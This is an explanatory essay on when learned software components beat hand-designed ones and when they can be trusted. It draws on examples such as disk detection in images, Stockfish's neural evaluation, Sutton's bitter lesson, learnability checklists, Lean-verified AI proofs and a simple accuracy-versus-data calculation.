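# When learned components outperform hand-designed ones, and when they can be trusted

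## Learned, hand-designed and hybrid components

A component is a part of a computer system with its own inputs, outputs and job. For example, one component of a camera removes noise from the picture, and one component of a chess program estimates which side is winning. A component is hand-designed if engineers work out what it should do and specify that directly, through rules, equations or an algorithm. It is learned if they start with a flexible mathematical function, usually a neural network, and use a training procedure to set its behaviour from data or by trial and error against a score. Many systems are hybrids that combine both kinds of component.

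### One task, two programs

Dagès, Cohen and Bruckstein (2023), in *A model is worth tens of thousands of examples*, built both a hand-designed and a learned program to find a disk in a noisy image. Each image is 201 pixels on a side and shows a disk of one shade of grey on a background of another. The radius is between 10 and 40 pixels, and the centre can be up to 50 pixels from the middle of the image along either axis. Blur and random noise degrade the picture. Each program has to return the radius and the two coordinates of the centre.

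The hand-designed version uses Pointflow, an edge-tracing method that needs no training. It first blurs the image to suppress noise, then computes two vector fields from the blurred image *I*. The field *V*ₐ = ∇‖∇*I*‖ points towards the rim of the disk, where brightness changes fastest. The field *V*ᵣ = ∇*I*^⊥ is the brightness gradient turned through a right angle, so it runs along the rim. The program places 200 points in the image at random and moves each one along the average of the two fields, ½(*V*ₐ + *V*ᵣ). Some points stall in flat regions, and the program discards them. Others reach the rim and travel round it until they meet their own track. The program divides the length of each closed track by 2π to get the radius. To find the centre, it fits the equation of a circle, (*x* − *c*ₓ)² + (*y* − *c*ᵧ)² = *r*², to the points on each track and averages the results.

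For the learned version, which contains no such reasoning, Dagès and colleagues took three well-known image networks (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet), changed the last layer to output three numbers, and trained them on images labelled with the true radius and centre. Training adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to reduce the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the network's numbers and the true ones. The networks needed a great many labelled images.

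Such a network is given no definition of a radius. In *From Compass and Ruler to Convolution and Nonlinearity*, Dagès, Lindenbaum and Bruckstein (2023) studied an easier version of the task, with a single-layer network and the disk always in the middle. They had to work out afterwards which notion of radius the network had learned, and found a blend of the radius of a one-dimensional signal and a quantity derived from the perimeter. Networks like AlexNet are much larger and far harder to analyse.

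### A difference of degree

According to *Model-Based Deep Learning* (Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd, 2022), hand-designed and learned methods, like the two disk programs, are made by the same procedure. Engineers choose a form for the rule, tune its parameters, then evaluate the result. People can tune a few parameters by hand, but when there are many, an algorithm does it and engineers call the tuning "training". Shlezinger and colleagues therefore treat hand-designed and learned methods as the ends of a continuum. Toward the learned end, rules are less specific to the problem and have more parameters.

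Pointflow supports this. People set its blur width, its step size, and its thresholds for when a track counts as closed and when a point counts as stuck. Dagès and colleagues also used data to choose between methods. They had considered estimating the centre by averaging the points on each track, but switched to fitting a circle after seeing on validation images that averaging was not the best method. They tried the same fit for the radius, found no improvement, and kept the cruder length measurement.

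Human choices shaped the networks just as much. Dagès and colleagues used the well-known architectures because they could not get a small one of their own to train properly. They chose squared error as the score, rescaled the target numbers to help training, and used validation images to set the training step size. They also generated every training image from an exact equation for a blurred, noisy disk, so the networks received knowledge of the problem through the examples rather than the code.

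Synthetic training data has its own pitfalls. *Machine learning*, a chapter of a textbook on imaging, warns that a noise-removing network trained on Gaussian noise will fail on real photographs. Real sensor noise depends on the brightness of each pixel, and the camera's processing then alters it. Whoever generates the training data therefore has to model the camera accurately, which is itself a form of hand design.

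In the middle of the continuum, people know the structure of the problem but not all of its details. Shlezinger and Routtenberg (2022), in *Discriminative and Generative Learning for Linear Estimation of Random Signals [Lecture Notes]*, work through a case in which a measurement *x* is related to a wanted signal *y* by *x* = *Hy* + *w*, where *w* is noise and the matrix *H* is unknown. An engineer can use data to estimate *H* and then derive the best estimator of *y* from the completed equation. Or the engineer can use only the knowledge that the best estimator is linear, and fit that estimator to the data directly. Both approaches combine data with prior knowledge, which is what designers know about a problem before they see data and build into the component.

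An earlier survey, also titled *Model-Based Deep Learning* (2020), calls a complete separation of the literature into the two camps "subjective and debatable". It focuses mainly on hybrids that keep an established algorithm and replace some of its parts with trained ones. These typically need less training data than a general-purpose network, and they can work where the designers' knowledge is incomplete. The two labels are still useful as long as they describe where most of a system's behaviour comes from. Nearly all of Pointflow's behaviour comes from geometry that people wrote down, while that of the trained networks comes from parameters set by training.

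Built-in knowledge can also be wrong. Model mismatch is the gap between a hand-designed component's assumptions and the real process. Some mismatch does little harm. Shlezinger and colleagues point out that a common model of image noise implies pixels with negative brightness, which do not exist, but engineers use it anyway because it keeps the mathematics simple. Mismatch can also lead to a wrong answer. For example, Pointflow, as Dagès and colleagues set it up, assumes one circular edge per image, so given two disks of different sizes, it would average their outlines into a radius that matches neither.

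### What learning displaced and what it left alone

Designers still have to choose between the two approaches because learning has taken over some jobs completely and left others untouched. For decades, researchers wrote image-processing methods by hand. They sharpened blurred pictures with inverse filters, removed noise by assuming that images are mostly smooth, and filled in missing colours with carefully tuned interpolation. They also wrote feature detectors for recognising objects, such as the Canny edge detector and SIFT, which finds points that stay recognisable when an image is rotated or resized. Networks that learn their own features then displaced most of these methods. *Machine learning* attributes the timing to the combined arrival of large datasets, fast graphics processors and reusable network designs, and estimates that a job that once took a decade of hand-tuning came to take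 roughly a weekend of training. According to the same chapter, a learned method needs data and computing power, and it can fill a picture with plausible detail that the camera never recorded.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton drew on histories like this one for his "bitter lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat built-in human knowledge. Yet spreadsheets and databases still use hand-designed algorithms for multiplication and sorting.

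In chess, both outcomes occur inside one program. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, searches through possible continuations and assigns a value to the positions it reaches. For years it calculated that value with a formula that experts built from chess concepts and tuned through large numbers of test games. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that does the same job inside the same hand-written search, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes. They trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions. The expert formula was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to the project's wiki, which the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration* quotes. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap of that size means the stronger side takes about 81% of the available points. The developers deleted the expert formula in August 2023, and Stockfish's release notes for version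 16.1 present that release as the move to a fully network-based evaluation. The search algorithm and the rules for how pieces move are still hand-written.

### Code that defines a problem and code that theorises about it

*The bitter lesson has a boundary*, an undated note on software design, proposes an explanation for this pattern. It distinguishes code that implements the definition of a problem from code that implements a theory about the problem, and argues that learning replaces only the second kind. A correct multiplier does exactly what multiplication requires, which leaves nothing for data to improve. An edge detector implements a theory of what seeing requires, so it could meet its specification perfectly and still fall short because the theory was inadequate. In chess, the legal moves define the game, while "control the centre" and "keep the king safe" are theories about how to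 play it well.

The idea has a forerunner in software engineering. In 1980 Meir Lehman sorted programs into three types. Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) describes them with long extracts. An S-program computes a function defined entirely by a formal specification, such as the lowest common multiple of two integers. A P-program addresses a problem that people may be able to state exactly but can solve only approximately. Lehman's example is chess. The best move can be defined exactly, by laying out every possible continuation of the game and working backwards from the results, but the tree of continuations is far too large to build, so every practical program approximates. An E-program mechanises a human activity, such as stock trading, where even the statement of the problem involves opinion.

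Lehman's treatment of chess exposes a weakness in the simple version of the contrast. An exact specification rules out learning only if someone also has a practical procedure for meeting it. *The bitter lesson has a boundary* acknowledges this for vehicle routing and job scheduling. Code that checks a delivery route's length and whether it obeys the constraints can define the problem, but code that searches for good routes is still a theory of how to find them, and learned methods increasingly beat hand-written ones at that search.

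It is also hard to tell in advance which kind of code one is writing. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), a commentary on the same paper, Lehman held that engineers can always keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module could be an S-program. If so, the exactness of a module is little evidence of which kind of program it belongs to. An edge detector can be a flawless S-program even though the decision to divide seeing into edges, corners and keypoints is a theory about vision. *The bitter lesson has a boundary* reaches a similar view, and its warning sign is a set of parts that each work but together do not produce the ability people wanted. In vision, that sign became visible only after learned features had done better, so the distinction between kinds of code explains past cases better than it predicts new ones.

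Specialists still disagree about which knowledge counts as hand-designed. Vincent Sitzmann has described three-dimensional structure as a hand-crafted representation that learning should replace. In a reply, *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a laboratory at Brown University argues that objects really do have three-dimensional shape and that anyone can measure it. The laboratory notes that medical imaging treats a CT scan as raw data, even though software reconstructs it from X-ray projections. It also makes a weaker comparison between some models of 3D objects, which train on fewer than a million examples, and image generators, which use billions of pictures. These models do different jobs, and the laboratory acknowledges that its efficiency claim needs more quantification. Its distinction between a physical quantity and the digital encoding of that quantity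 is more useful. For example, storing a cup's shape as a mesh is a design decision that might turn out badly, even though the shape itself is a fact.

Explicit rules no longer have to come from people. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) was motivated by a chess competition in which illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model from Google. The same model was used to write a legality checker in ordinary code. A search procedure ran candidate checkers in the game, returned the errors to the model for another attempt, and stopped once every move was legal, which took 64 rounds for chess. During play, the checker rejects any illegal move the model proposes, and the model tries again. In test runs on 145 games, the checkers let no illegal move through. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with its checkers won 56.3% of its matches against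 the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38.2%.

This is a hybrid that splits the work as the contrast would suggest, with code handling the rules and a trained model handling the strategy. But the checker is itself a learned component by the definition above, because trial and error against a score produced it, even though a programmer can read it line by line. Its clean record also comes from ten random test runs of each game, not from a proof that the code matches the rules.

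### Performance, reliability and trust

Performance is average quality on a stated measure and set of cases. For the disk programs, it is the mean squared error on a set of test images. The measure depends on an error criterion, which is a rule for scoring how wrong an output is. A criterion is clear when it takes little computation to apply and agrees with what people want.

Reliability is how rarely a component fails badly across all the conditions it meets in use. A component can have a low average error and still be unreliable. Suppose one disk program misses the radius by half a pixel every time, while another is exact on 999 images out of 1,000 and misses by 16 pixels on the last. Their mean squared errors are almost identical, at about 0.25. If the program guides a drill, the half-pixel errors may be acceptable, but the single 16-pixel error may be dangerous.

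In engineering, trusting a component means relying on it with evidence that its failures in use will stay within a stated limit. Hand-designed code sometimes makes that evidence easier to get. Anyone who reads Pointflow's code can see that if no track closes, the program has no outline and so no radius to report. The trained networks output three numbers for any image, even a blank one. But readable code can still produce wrong answers. Given a square, Pointflow would most likely follow its sides and report the perimeter divided by 2π as a radius. Lehman made the general point in 1980 that a program can be "formally correct but useless", or break its specification and still serve its users well.

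*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how far performance and reliability can diverge in current AI models. The exam, from Google, has 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when given four chances. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

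Part of that drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will give four right answers in a row only 89% of the time. The drop also varies widely between models with similar single-try scores. The five leaders were within two points of each other on single tries, but their consistency ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, so the single-try score gave almost no indication of which one to rely on.

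Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots and the 86% is not a failure rate for everyday use. Their definition of reliability, consistent correctness on repeats and close variants, is also narrower than the one above, since it counts every wrong answer equally and covers only the conditions in the exam. Whether 92% is good enough depends on the limit somebody sets, and it might be enough for sorting holiday photographs but would not be for reading warning lights.

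Anyone deciding how to build a component needs to know which properties of the task predict whether a learned component will outperform a hand-designed one. Researchers have proposed several lists of such properties. Two strong candidates are a clear error criterion, which gives training something definite to improve, and good prior knowledge, which lets a designer do well without data. A second question is whether the same properties also predict where people can trust the learned component in use. There is reason to doubt that they do, because training reduces average error on the training examples, while trust depends on rare, severe failures, often in conditions those examples did not cover.

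## Checklists for choosing tasks suited to learning, and how they have held up

The best-known checklist comes from *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017), a paper by an economist and a computer scientist published in *Science* in December 2017. It starts from a limit on hand design described by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, which is that people know more than they can tell. For example, people can recognise faces but can't write down the rules for doing it, so for decades nobody could program a computer to do it well. Training avoids this problem because it needs examples instead of rules. The paper then gives eight criteria for identifying tasks that supply what training needs.

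| Criterion | Reason given in 2017 |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Training fits a function from one to the other, such as from a loan application to the chance of default. |
| Large digital data sets of input-output pairs | Accuracy keeps rising with more examples, but a network misses any pattern that depends on variables absent from the data. |
| Clear feedback, with definable goals and measures | A network that copies people's decisions also copies their mistakes. A measure of the whole outcome, such as traffic flow across a city, is a better target. |
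| No long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense | Networks learn associations well but plan badly. |
| No need for a detailed explanation | A network's weights often do not correspond to the concepts that people reason with. |
| Tolerance for error, and no need for provably correct answers | Learned methods are statistical, so training rarely reaches 100% accuracy. |
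| A phenomenon that does not change rapidly | Learned methods work well only when future cases resemble the training cases. |
| No specialised dexterity or mobility | Robots were still clumsy. |

Two of these criteria have little to do with how well a network performs. A network is no harder to train when a customer wants an explanation or cannot tolerate mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell describe tolerance for error as a constraint on adoption. The checklist therefore mixes the question of where learning performs well with that of where people can rely on it.

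It also mostly compares machine learning with human workers, not with hand-designed software. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (Simeone, 2018) repeated the eight criteria as guidance on when to train a component instead of engineering one. The tutorial *A Very Brief Introduction to Machine Learning With Applications to Communication Systems* (Simeone, 2018) added an initial condition that conventional design must have failed in one of two ways. In a "model deficit", nobody has a good mathematical description of the problem, as with predicting which videos people will want next. In an "algorithm deficit", the description exists but the best algorithm derived from it is too slow to use. For example, engineers may know exactly how a radio channel distorts a signal but still lack a fast enough algorithm to decode it.

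With an algorithm deficit, engineers can use the known equations to simulate transmissions and count how often a trained decoder fails. With a model deficit, they have no model to simulate from, so any guarantee depends on the training data being representative of the transmissions the decoder will receive. Prior knowledge can therefore help justify trust in a component even if all of its behaviour was learned.

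### Tasks that a machine can practise

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell made one exception to their criterion about long reasoning, for chess and Go. Both games require planning, but a computer can simulate them quickly and perfectly, so a program can generate millions of correctly labelled examples. The ability to generate examples by simulation became the main condition in later checklists, although in 2017 it had seemed peculiar to games.

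In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that verifiability had become the best predictor of what AI can learn. The environment has to be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each attempt. Karpathy said these conditions determine how far an AI can practise something. Chess is resettable because a program can replay the same opening a million times, which is impossible with a real diplomatic negotiation.

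The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar argument about checking answers. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives five conditions under which AI is easy to train on a task:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
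5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

The reasoning is that a network learns from many small adjustments, and these conditions maximise the number of adjustments and the information in each. Some tasks, such as sudoku, take a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking a new diet takes years, even though proposing one is quick. The first and fourth conditions concern whether the score agrees with what people want, and a fast check with exploitable flaws fails the fourth. The second and third concern the time and resources needed to compute the score, so all four together amount to a clear error criterion.

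Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for competition mathematics or a good set of test cases for code. Verifiability therefore depends partly on hand design by engineers.

The main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves the best ones. One problem it worked on was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one. The usual worry that a learned component will fail on new cases doesn't apply here, because people want only one good answer to one problem, and they can measure how good it is. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

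The evidence offered for the general law is weaker. Wei notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

### Computation against built-in knowledge

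If Richard Sutton is right, a checklist item about prior knowledge will eventually stop holding. In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a score), argued that researchers habitually design for the computing power they have. When computation is fixed, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system, and it helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper. Over slightly longer than a typical research project, general methods based on search and learning get far more of it, while the knowledge-based system plateaus. The built-in knowledge can even complicate the system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

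The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen replied to Sutton in a set of undated notes. He begins with Sutton's first example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and counts it as a hybrid. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. One feature gave a rook about half the usual credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers thought this feature was critical to the second game of the match.

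AlphaZero, a later system from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone, which supports Sutton's view. Nielsen complains that Sutton wrote "ultimately" without giving engineers a date. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware. If so, an engineer who followed the bitter lesson in 1997 would have lost the match, even though the lesson was right about the long run.

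Nielsen also quotes two scientists on problems where built-in knowledge still helps. According to the physicist Kyle Cranmer, some calculations in particle physics are almost hopeless for standard networks but work once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. This condition is close to Simeone's model deficit, and it is more useful to designers than Sutton's version because they can assess it before the project starts.

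In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026), who studies language processing, asks where the knowledge in a trained system comes from. Rogers separates a hard reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a soft one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. People wrote the text that large language models train on, so human knowledge enters through the data, as it did with the synthetic disk images, even though the models' success seems to support both readings. Sutton made a similar point in a September 2025 interview, describing language models as a way of using massive computation and also of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

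Rogers thinks people drew the wrong conclusion about this from games, because a game supplies its own information and language does not. Synthetic text can teach a model what a summary looks like, but the facts in the summary have to come from people. This is convincing for facts such as who won an election, but less so for mathematics, where a program can confirm a new theorem that no person knew. If Rogers is right, training a component may save its designer the work of writing rules, but the designer still has to collect human knowledge as data.

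### Stable and unstable worlds

An older debate in psychology produced a checklist for when to trust an expert's snap judgement. Daniel Kahneman had documented the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition works. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to predict, and the expert must have had the chance to learn its regularities through long practice with feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions are met.

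Trained programs need regularity and feedback for much the same reasons as human experts do. But Kahneman and Klein accepted that simple statistical formulas often beat experts in noisy environments, because people don't apply weak clues consistently and formulas do. An unpredictable environment therefore limits how well any method can perform, but it doesn't determine which method is best.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a firmer view on that second question. His "stable-world principle" holds that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, and that simple rules can beat them elsewhere. Fitting a parameter to past data assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a simple rule relies on fewer such assumptions. One of his examples is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels in the United States from what people searched for. It underestimated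 the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009, which came outside the usual season, and after a redesign it overestimated flu for long periods. Gigerenzer and colleagues compared it with a rule that needs no training, which predicts that the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness will match the latest official figure. From 2007 to 2015, the rule had the smaller average error.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's criterion about change offers a partial reply to Gigerenzer's argument. They say that success depends on how fast the phenomenon changes relative to how fast new training data arrives. Spammers change their methods constantly, but learned spam filters keep up because new emails arrive even faster. The flu rule also succeeded because it used fresh data. Google Flu Trends is therefore better evidence against learned models that adapt too slowly than against learned models in general. Gigerenzer's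 argument is strongest where fresh data cannot help, as with a financial crisis or war unlike any on record.

### Proofs that the 2017 criteria would have ruled out

Under two of the eight criteria, problems that need long reasoning or provably correct answers were poorly suited to machine learning. Research mathematics needs both, but on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

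Both concern linear programming, the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as the cost of a delivery plan, subject to linear constraints. With *d* variables and *n* constraints, the allowed plans *x* satisfy *Ax* ≤ *b* and form a many-sided solid in *d* dimensions, called a polyhedron. A best plan, if there is one, is normally at a corner. The textbook simplex method moves from corner to corner along the edges until it reaches such a corner.

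The diameter of a polyhedron is the smallest number of edges that is enough to connect any two of its corners. In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with *n* facets in *d* dimensions always has a diameter of at most *n* − *d*. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter was only about 5% over the limit. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in *n* and *d* bounds the diameter, remains open. If it is false, no version of the simplex method that only walks along edges can be fast in every case.

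The AI proof disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture by constructing polyhedra whose diameter grows faster than any polynomial. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. The same release also included a proof of the sunflower conjecture, the subject of another of Kalai's collaborations.

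The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, which means that a polynomial in *n* and *d* alone bounds the number of arithmetic steps. Mathematicians have known how to solve linear programs in polynomial time since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of steps could grow with the number of digits in the data.

Huiberts, who works on linear programming, believed the Hirsch result without having read the proof, because it came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules. Huiberts is less impressed by the practical consequences, because the smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and real simplex software uses tricks that the edge-walking model leaves out.

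The criterion about long reasoning described what the networks of 2017 could not do, and it no longer holds. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell did not predict that it would last, since they had limited their criteria to the methods then dominant. The reason behind the criterion about provable correctness does still hold, because a trained model still produces wrong proofs. In October, OpenAI released an earlier batch of results from an internal model alongside *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of that batch, marks the results that have a Lean formalisation and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

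Lean, a hand-designed component, guarantees that the proof is correct, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A better version of the 2017 criterion would allow learned components where errors are intolerable, provided something reliable checks each output before anyone uses it. This works in mathematics because there is time to check a proof before using it, whereas a car's steering controller has to act before anyone knows whether its decision was right.

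The proofs also fit Wei's forecast, but they do not establish that AI succeeds because the work is easy to check. That would also require seeing how AI does on work that is hard to check.

### Progress without an automatic check

Some evidence on such work comes from a large survey by Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They took 6,648 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do at work, and wrote 12,078 concrete examples. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example. People with experience of the job rated the answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them, with 7 or more meaning usable without edits.

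On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. The success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Earlier studies had found a much steeper decline on benchmarks made up largely of coding tasks. Averaged over all the models, success rates ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

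This fits poorly with Wei's law, which says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Few of these tasks can be checked automatically, yet progress was broad. That does not refute the law, however. Skills that models acquire on checkable problems may carry over to others, and developers also train models on human ratings, which are a slow and noisy kind of check. The sample also favours tasks that suit AI, because Mertens and colleagues first used GPT-4 to discard tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to cut the time needed by at least 10%. And raters judged only 27% of answers to be better than an average worker's, so much of the success consists of adequate work.

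A direct test would measure whether success rises faster on the easily checked tasks. This requires a verifiability score for every task, and such scores now exist for the same catalogue.

### Eight dimensions that move together

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, built an index of how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 O*NET tasks by reinforcement learning. A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first decides whether a task needs a physical body. If so, the task scores zero, as about 44% did. Otherwise the model gives it from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

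- how objectively someone can verify the result
- how cheaply software can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information is visible
- how little the cases vary
- how few decisions depend on earlier ones
- how frequent and specific the feedback is
- how easily software can operate the tools
- whether the work leaves something concrete to grade

The index is 100 × (*S* − 1)/9, where *S* is the average of the eight scores. Data entry clerks have the highest index of any occupation, at 76.1, and 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero.

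In principle this could show which items on the checklists matter, but the dimensions overlap. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between tasks. That combination captured 69.0% of the variation, compared with about 12.5% if the eight dimensions were unrelated, and it had positive weights on all eight. Only the dimension about tools was largely separate. Tasks that are easy to verify also tend to be easy to simulate and to give fast feedback, so if AI takes over the high-scoring tasks first, it will be hard to say which property was responsible.

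Some of that overlap may come from the scoring. The model rates all eight dimensions in one response, after naming the likely main obstacle, so a general impression of the task could affect every score. Two other language models ranked occupations very similarly, with correlations of about 0.97. That shows the index is stable, but models trained on similar text can make the same errors.

Another problem with averaging is that it lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by arguing that perfect verification is useless without simulation, and vice versa, but this is a reason not to average. A task that nobody can verify, with 1 on that dimension and 10 on the rest, would score 87.5, well above the average for data entry.

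Nobody has yet tested whether the index predicts which tasks AI will take over, and Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink name this as a next step. They also note that whether a task is actually automated depends on costs, wages and law as well as feasibility.

The index is even less useful as a guide to trust. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators rank high on it because instruments show the results of their actions quickly and clearly. But none of the eight dimensions covers how much harm a mistake could do or whether conditions will change, so a high score does not mean that AI trained for the job would be safe to use.

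### Properties to test

Experiments can do what surveys of tasks cannot, which is to change one property and hold the others fixed. Five properties from the checklists are specific enough to test in this way or by comparing matched cases:

- **A clear error criterion.** If it matters, then changing only the score a component trains on should change whether it beats the hand-designed alternative.
- **Good prior knowledge.** A hand-designed component should win when its assumptions are accurate and data is scarce, and lose ground as the assumptions get worse or the data grows.
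- **Representative data.** A learned component should keep its advantage in conditions that its training data or simulator covered, and may lose it elsewhere.
- **Slow change relative to new data.** Where conditions shift, frequent retraining should restore the advantage, and where fresh data is unavailable, a simple rule should do better.
- **An independent check on each output.** This should do little for the quality of a component's average attempt but a great deal for how far people can rely on the outputs that pass.

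## What theory says about accuracy, guarantees and testing

Without an experiment, a short calculation can show how prior knowledge and data trade off, at least for average accuracy. To justify trusting a component, engineers need a different kind of argument. They can limit the damage that a bad output does, or they can test the component until they have evidence that bad outputs are rare.

### When learning overtakes a fixed design

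Suppose a component predicts a number from *d* measurements, and the number is a weighted sum of those measurements plus random noise with variance *s*². Nobody can predict the noise, so even a predictor with perfect weights has a mean squared error of *s*², and any error above that is called excess error.

An engineer who designs the predictor by hand fixes its weights in advance. The predictor's excess error, *b*², is the average squared gap between its output and the true weighted sum. This error stays the same however many examples arrive, because the design does not use them.

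The learned predictor estimates its weights from *n* examples by least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on those examples. Noise in the examples pushes the estimates away from the true weights. In the simplest case, with one weight whose measurement always equals 1, the estimate is an average of *n* noisy numbers and has variance *s*²/*n*. With *d* weights, the errors in the estimates have a covariance of about *s*²Σ⁻¹/*n*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements. The expected excess error is the trace of Σ × *s*²Σ⁻¹/*n*, which is *s*²*d*/*n*, so each weight adds about *s*²/*n*.

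The learned predictor is more accurate when *s*²*d*/*n* < *b*², or *n* > *s*²*d*/*b*². With *s*² = 1 and *d* = 100, it overtakes a hand-designed predictor with *b*² = 0.1 after 1,000 examples. If the engineer knows the problem better and gets *b*² down to 0.01, learning needs 10,000 examples to catch up. If the design is exact (*b*² = 0), the learned predictor approaches its accuracy but never exceeds it.

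The rough formula underestimates the learned component's excess error when data is scarce. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the exact excess error is *s*²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1), which moves the crossover from 1,000 examples to 1,101. The correction is much larger when there are barely more examples than weights. With 110 examples, the exact excess error is about 11, while the rough formula gives 0.9.

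Prior knowledge can help the learned predictor too. An engineer who knows that only 10 of the 100 measurements matter can train a predictor with 10 weights, which becomes more accurate than the *b*² = 0.1 design after about 100 examples. Good prior knowledge therefore favours hand design only if the engineer can turn it into accurate weights. An engineer who knows which measurements matter, but not how much each one matters, is better off learning the weights from data.

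Real relationships are rarely exact weighted sums. If even the best weighted sum has an excess error of *a*², learning can outperform the hand-designed component only when *a*² is below *b*², and it then needs about *s*²*d*/(*b*² − *a*²) examples. A neural network can represent more relationships, which lowers *a*², but it has more parameters to estimate. The formula shows the direction of this trade-off, but plugging in a network's parameter count does not reliably give its size, because large networks often predict well with more parameters than training examples.

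The condition *b*² = 0 describes the finished component, and an engineer with an exact model may still not achieve it. Shlezinger and colleagues note that deriving a good rule can be hard even from an exact model. This is the algorithm deficit again, and a network trained on simulated data can then be more accurate than the hand-designed component.

### What more training data cannot fix

The calculation assumes that the component meets the same conditions in use as in training. If the true weights change after training, the learned predictor's excess error becomes *s*²*d*/*n* + *δ*, where *δ* is the average squared gap between the old weighted sum and the new one. More of the old data reduces only the first term, because it brings the predictor closer to weights that no longer apply.

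If *b*² now stands for the hand-designed predictor's mismatch in the new conditions, a learned predictor needs more than *s*²*d*/(*b*² − *δ*) examples to outperform it. With *b*² = 0.1, a shift of *δ* = 0.05 doubles the requirement from 1,000 examples to 2,000. If *δ* is 0.1 or more, no amount of data from the old conditions is enough.

A shift does less harm if the weights stay the same and only the mix of inputs changes, because more training data still brings the predictor closer to the right weights. More training data does not remove the error when the relationship between inputs and output changes, or when a weighted sum was only an approximation that suited the old inputs. Hand-designed components can have the same problem. An equation from physics may hold in the new conditions, but a formula that engineers tuned to the old ones probably will not.

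Shlezinger and Routtenberg (2022) found a similar pattern in the estimation problem from the first section, *x* = *Hy* + *w* with *H* unknown. Their "generative" estimator, which first estimates *H*, also uses built-in knowledge of how the entries of the signal *y* vary together, while their "discriminative" estimator is fitted directly without that knowledge. Both use data, so this compares more built-in knowledge with less.

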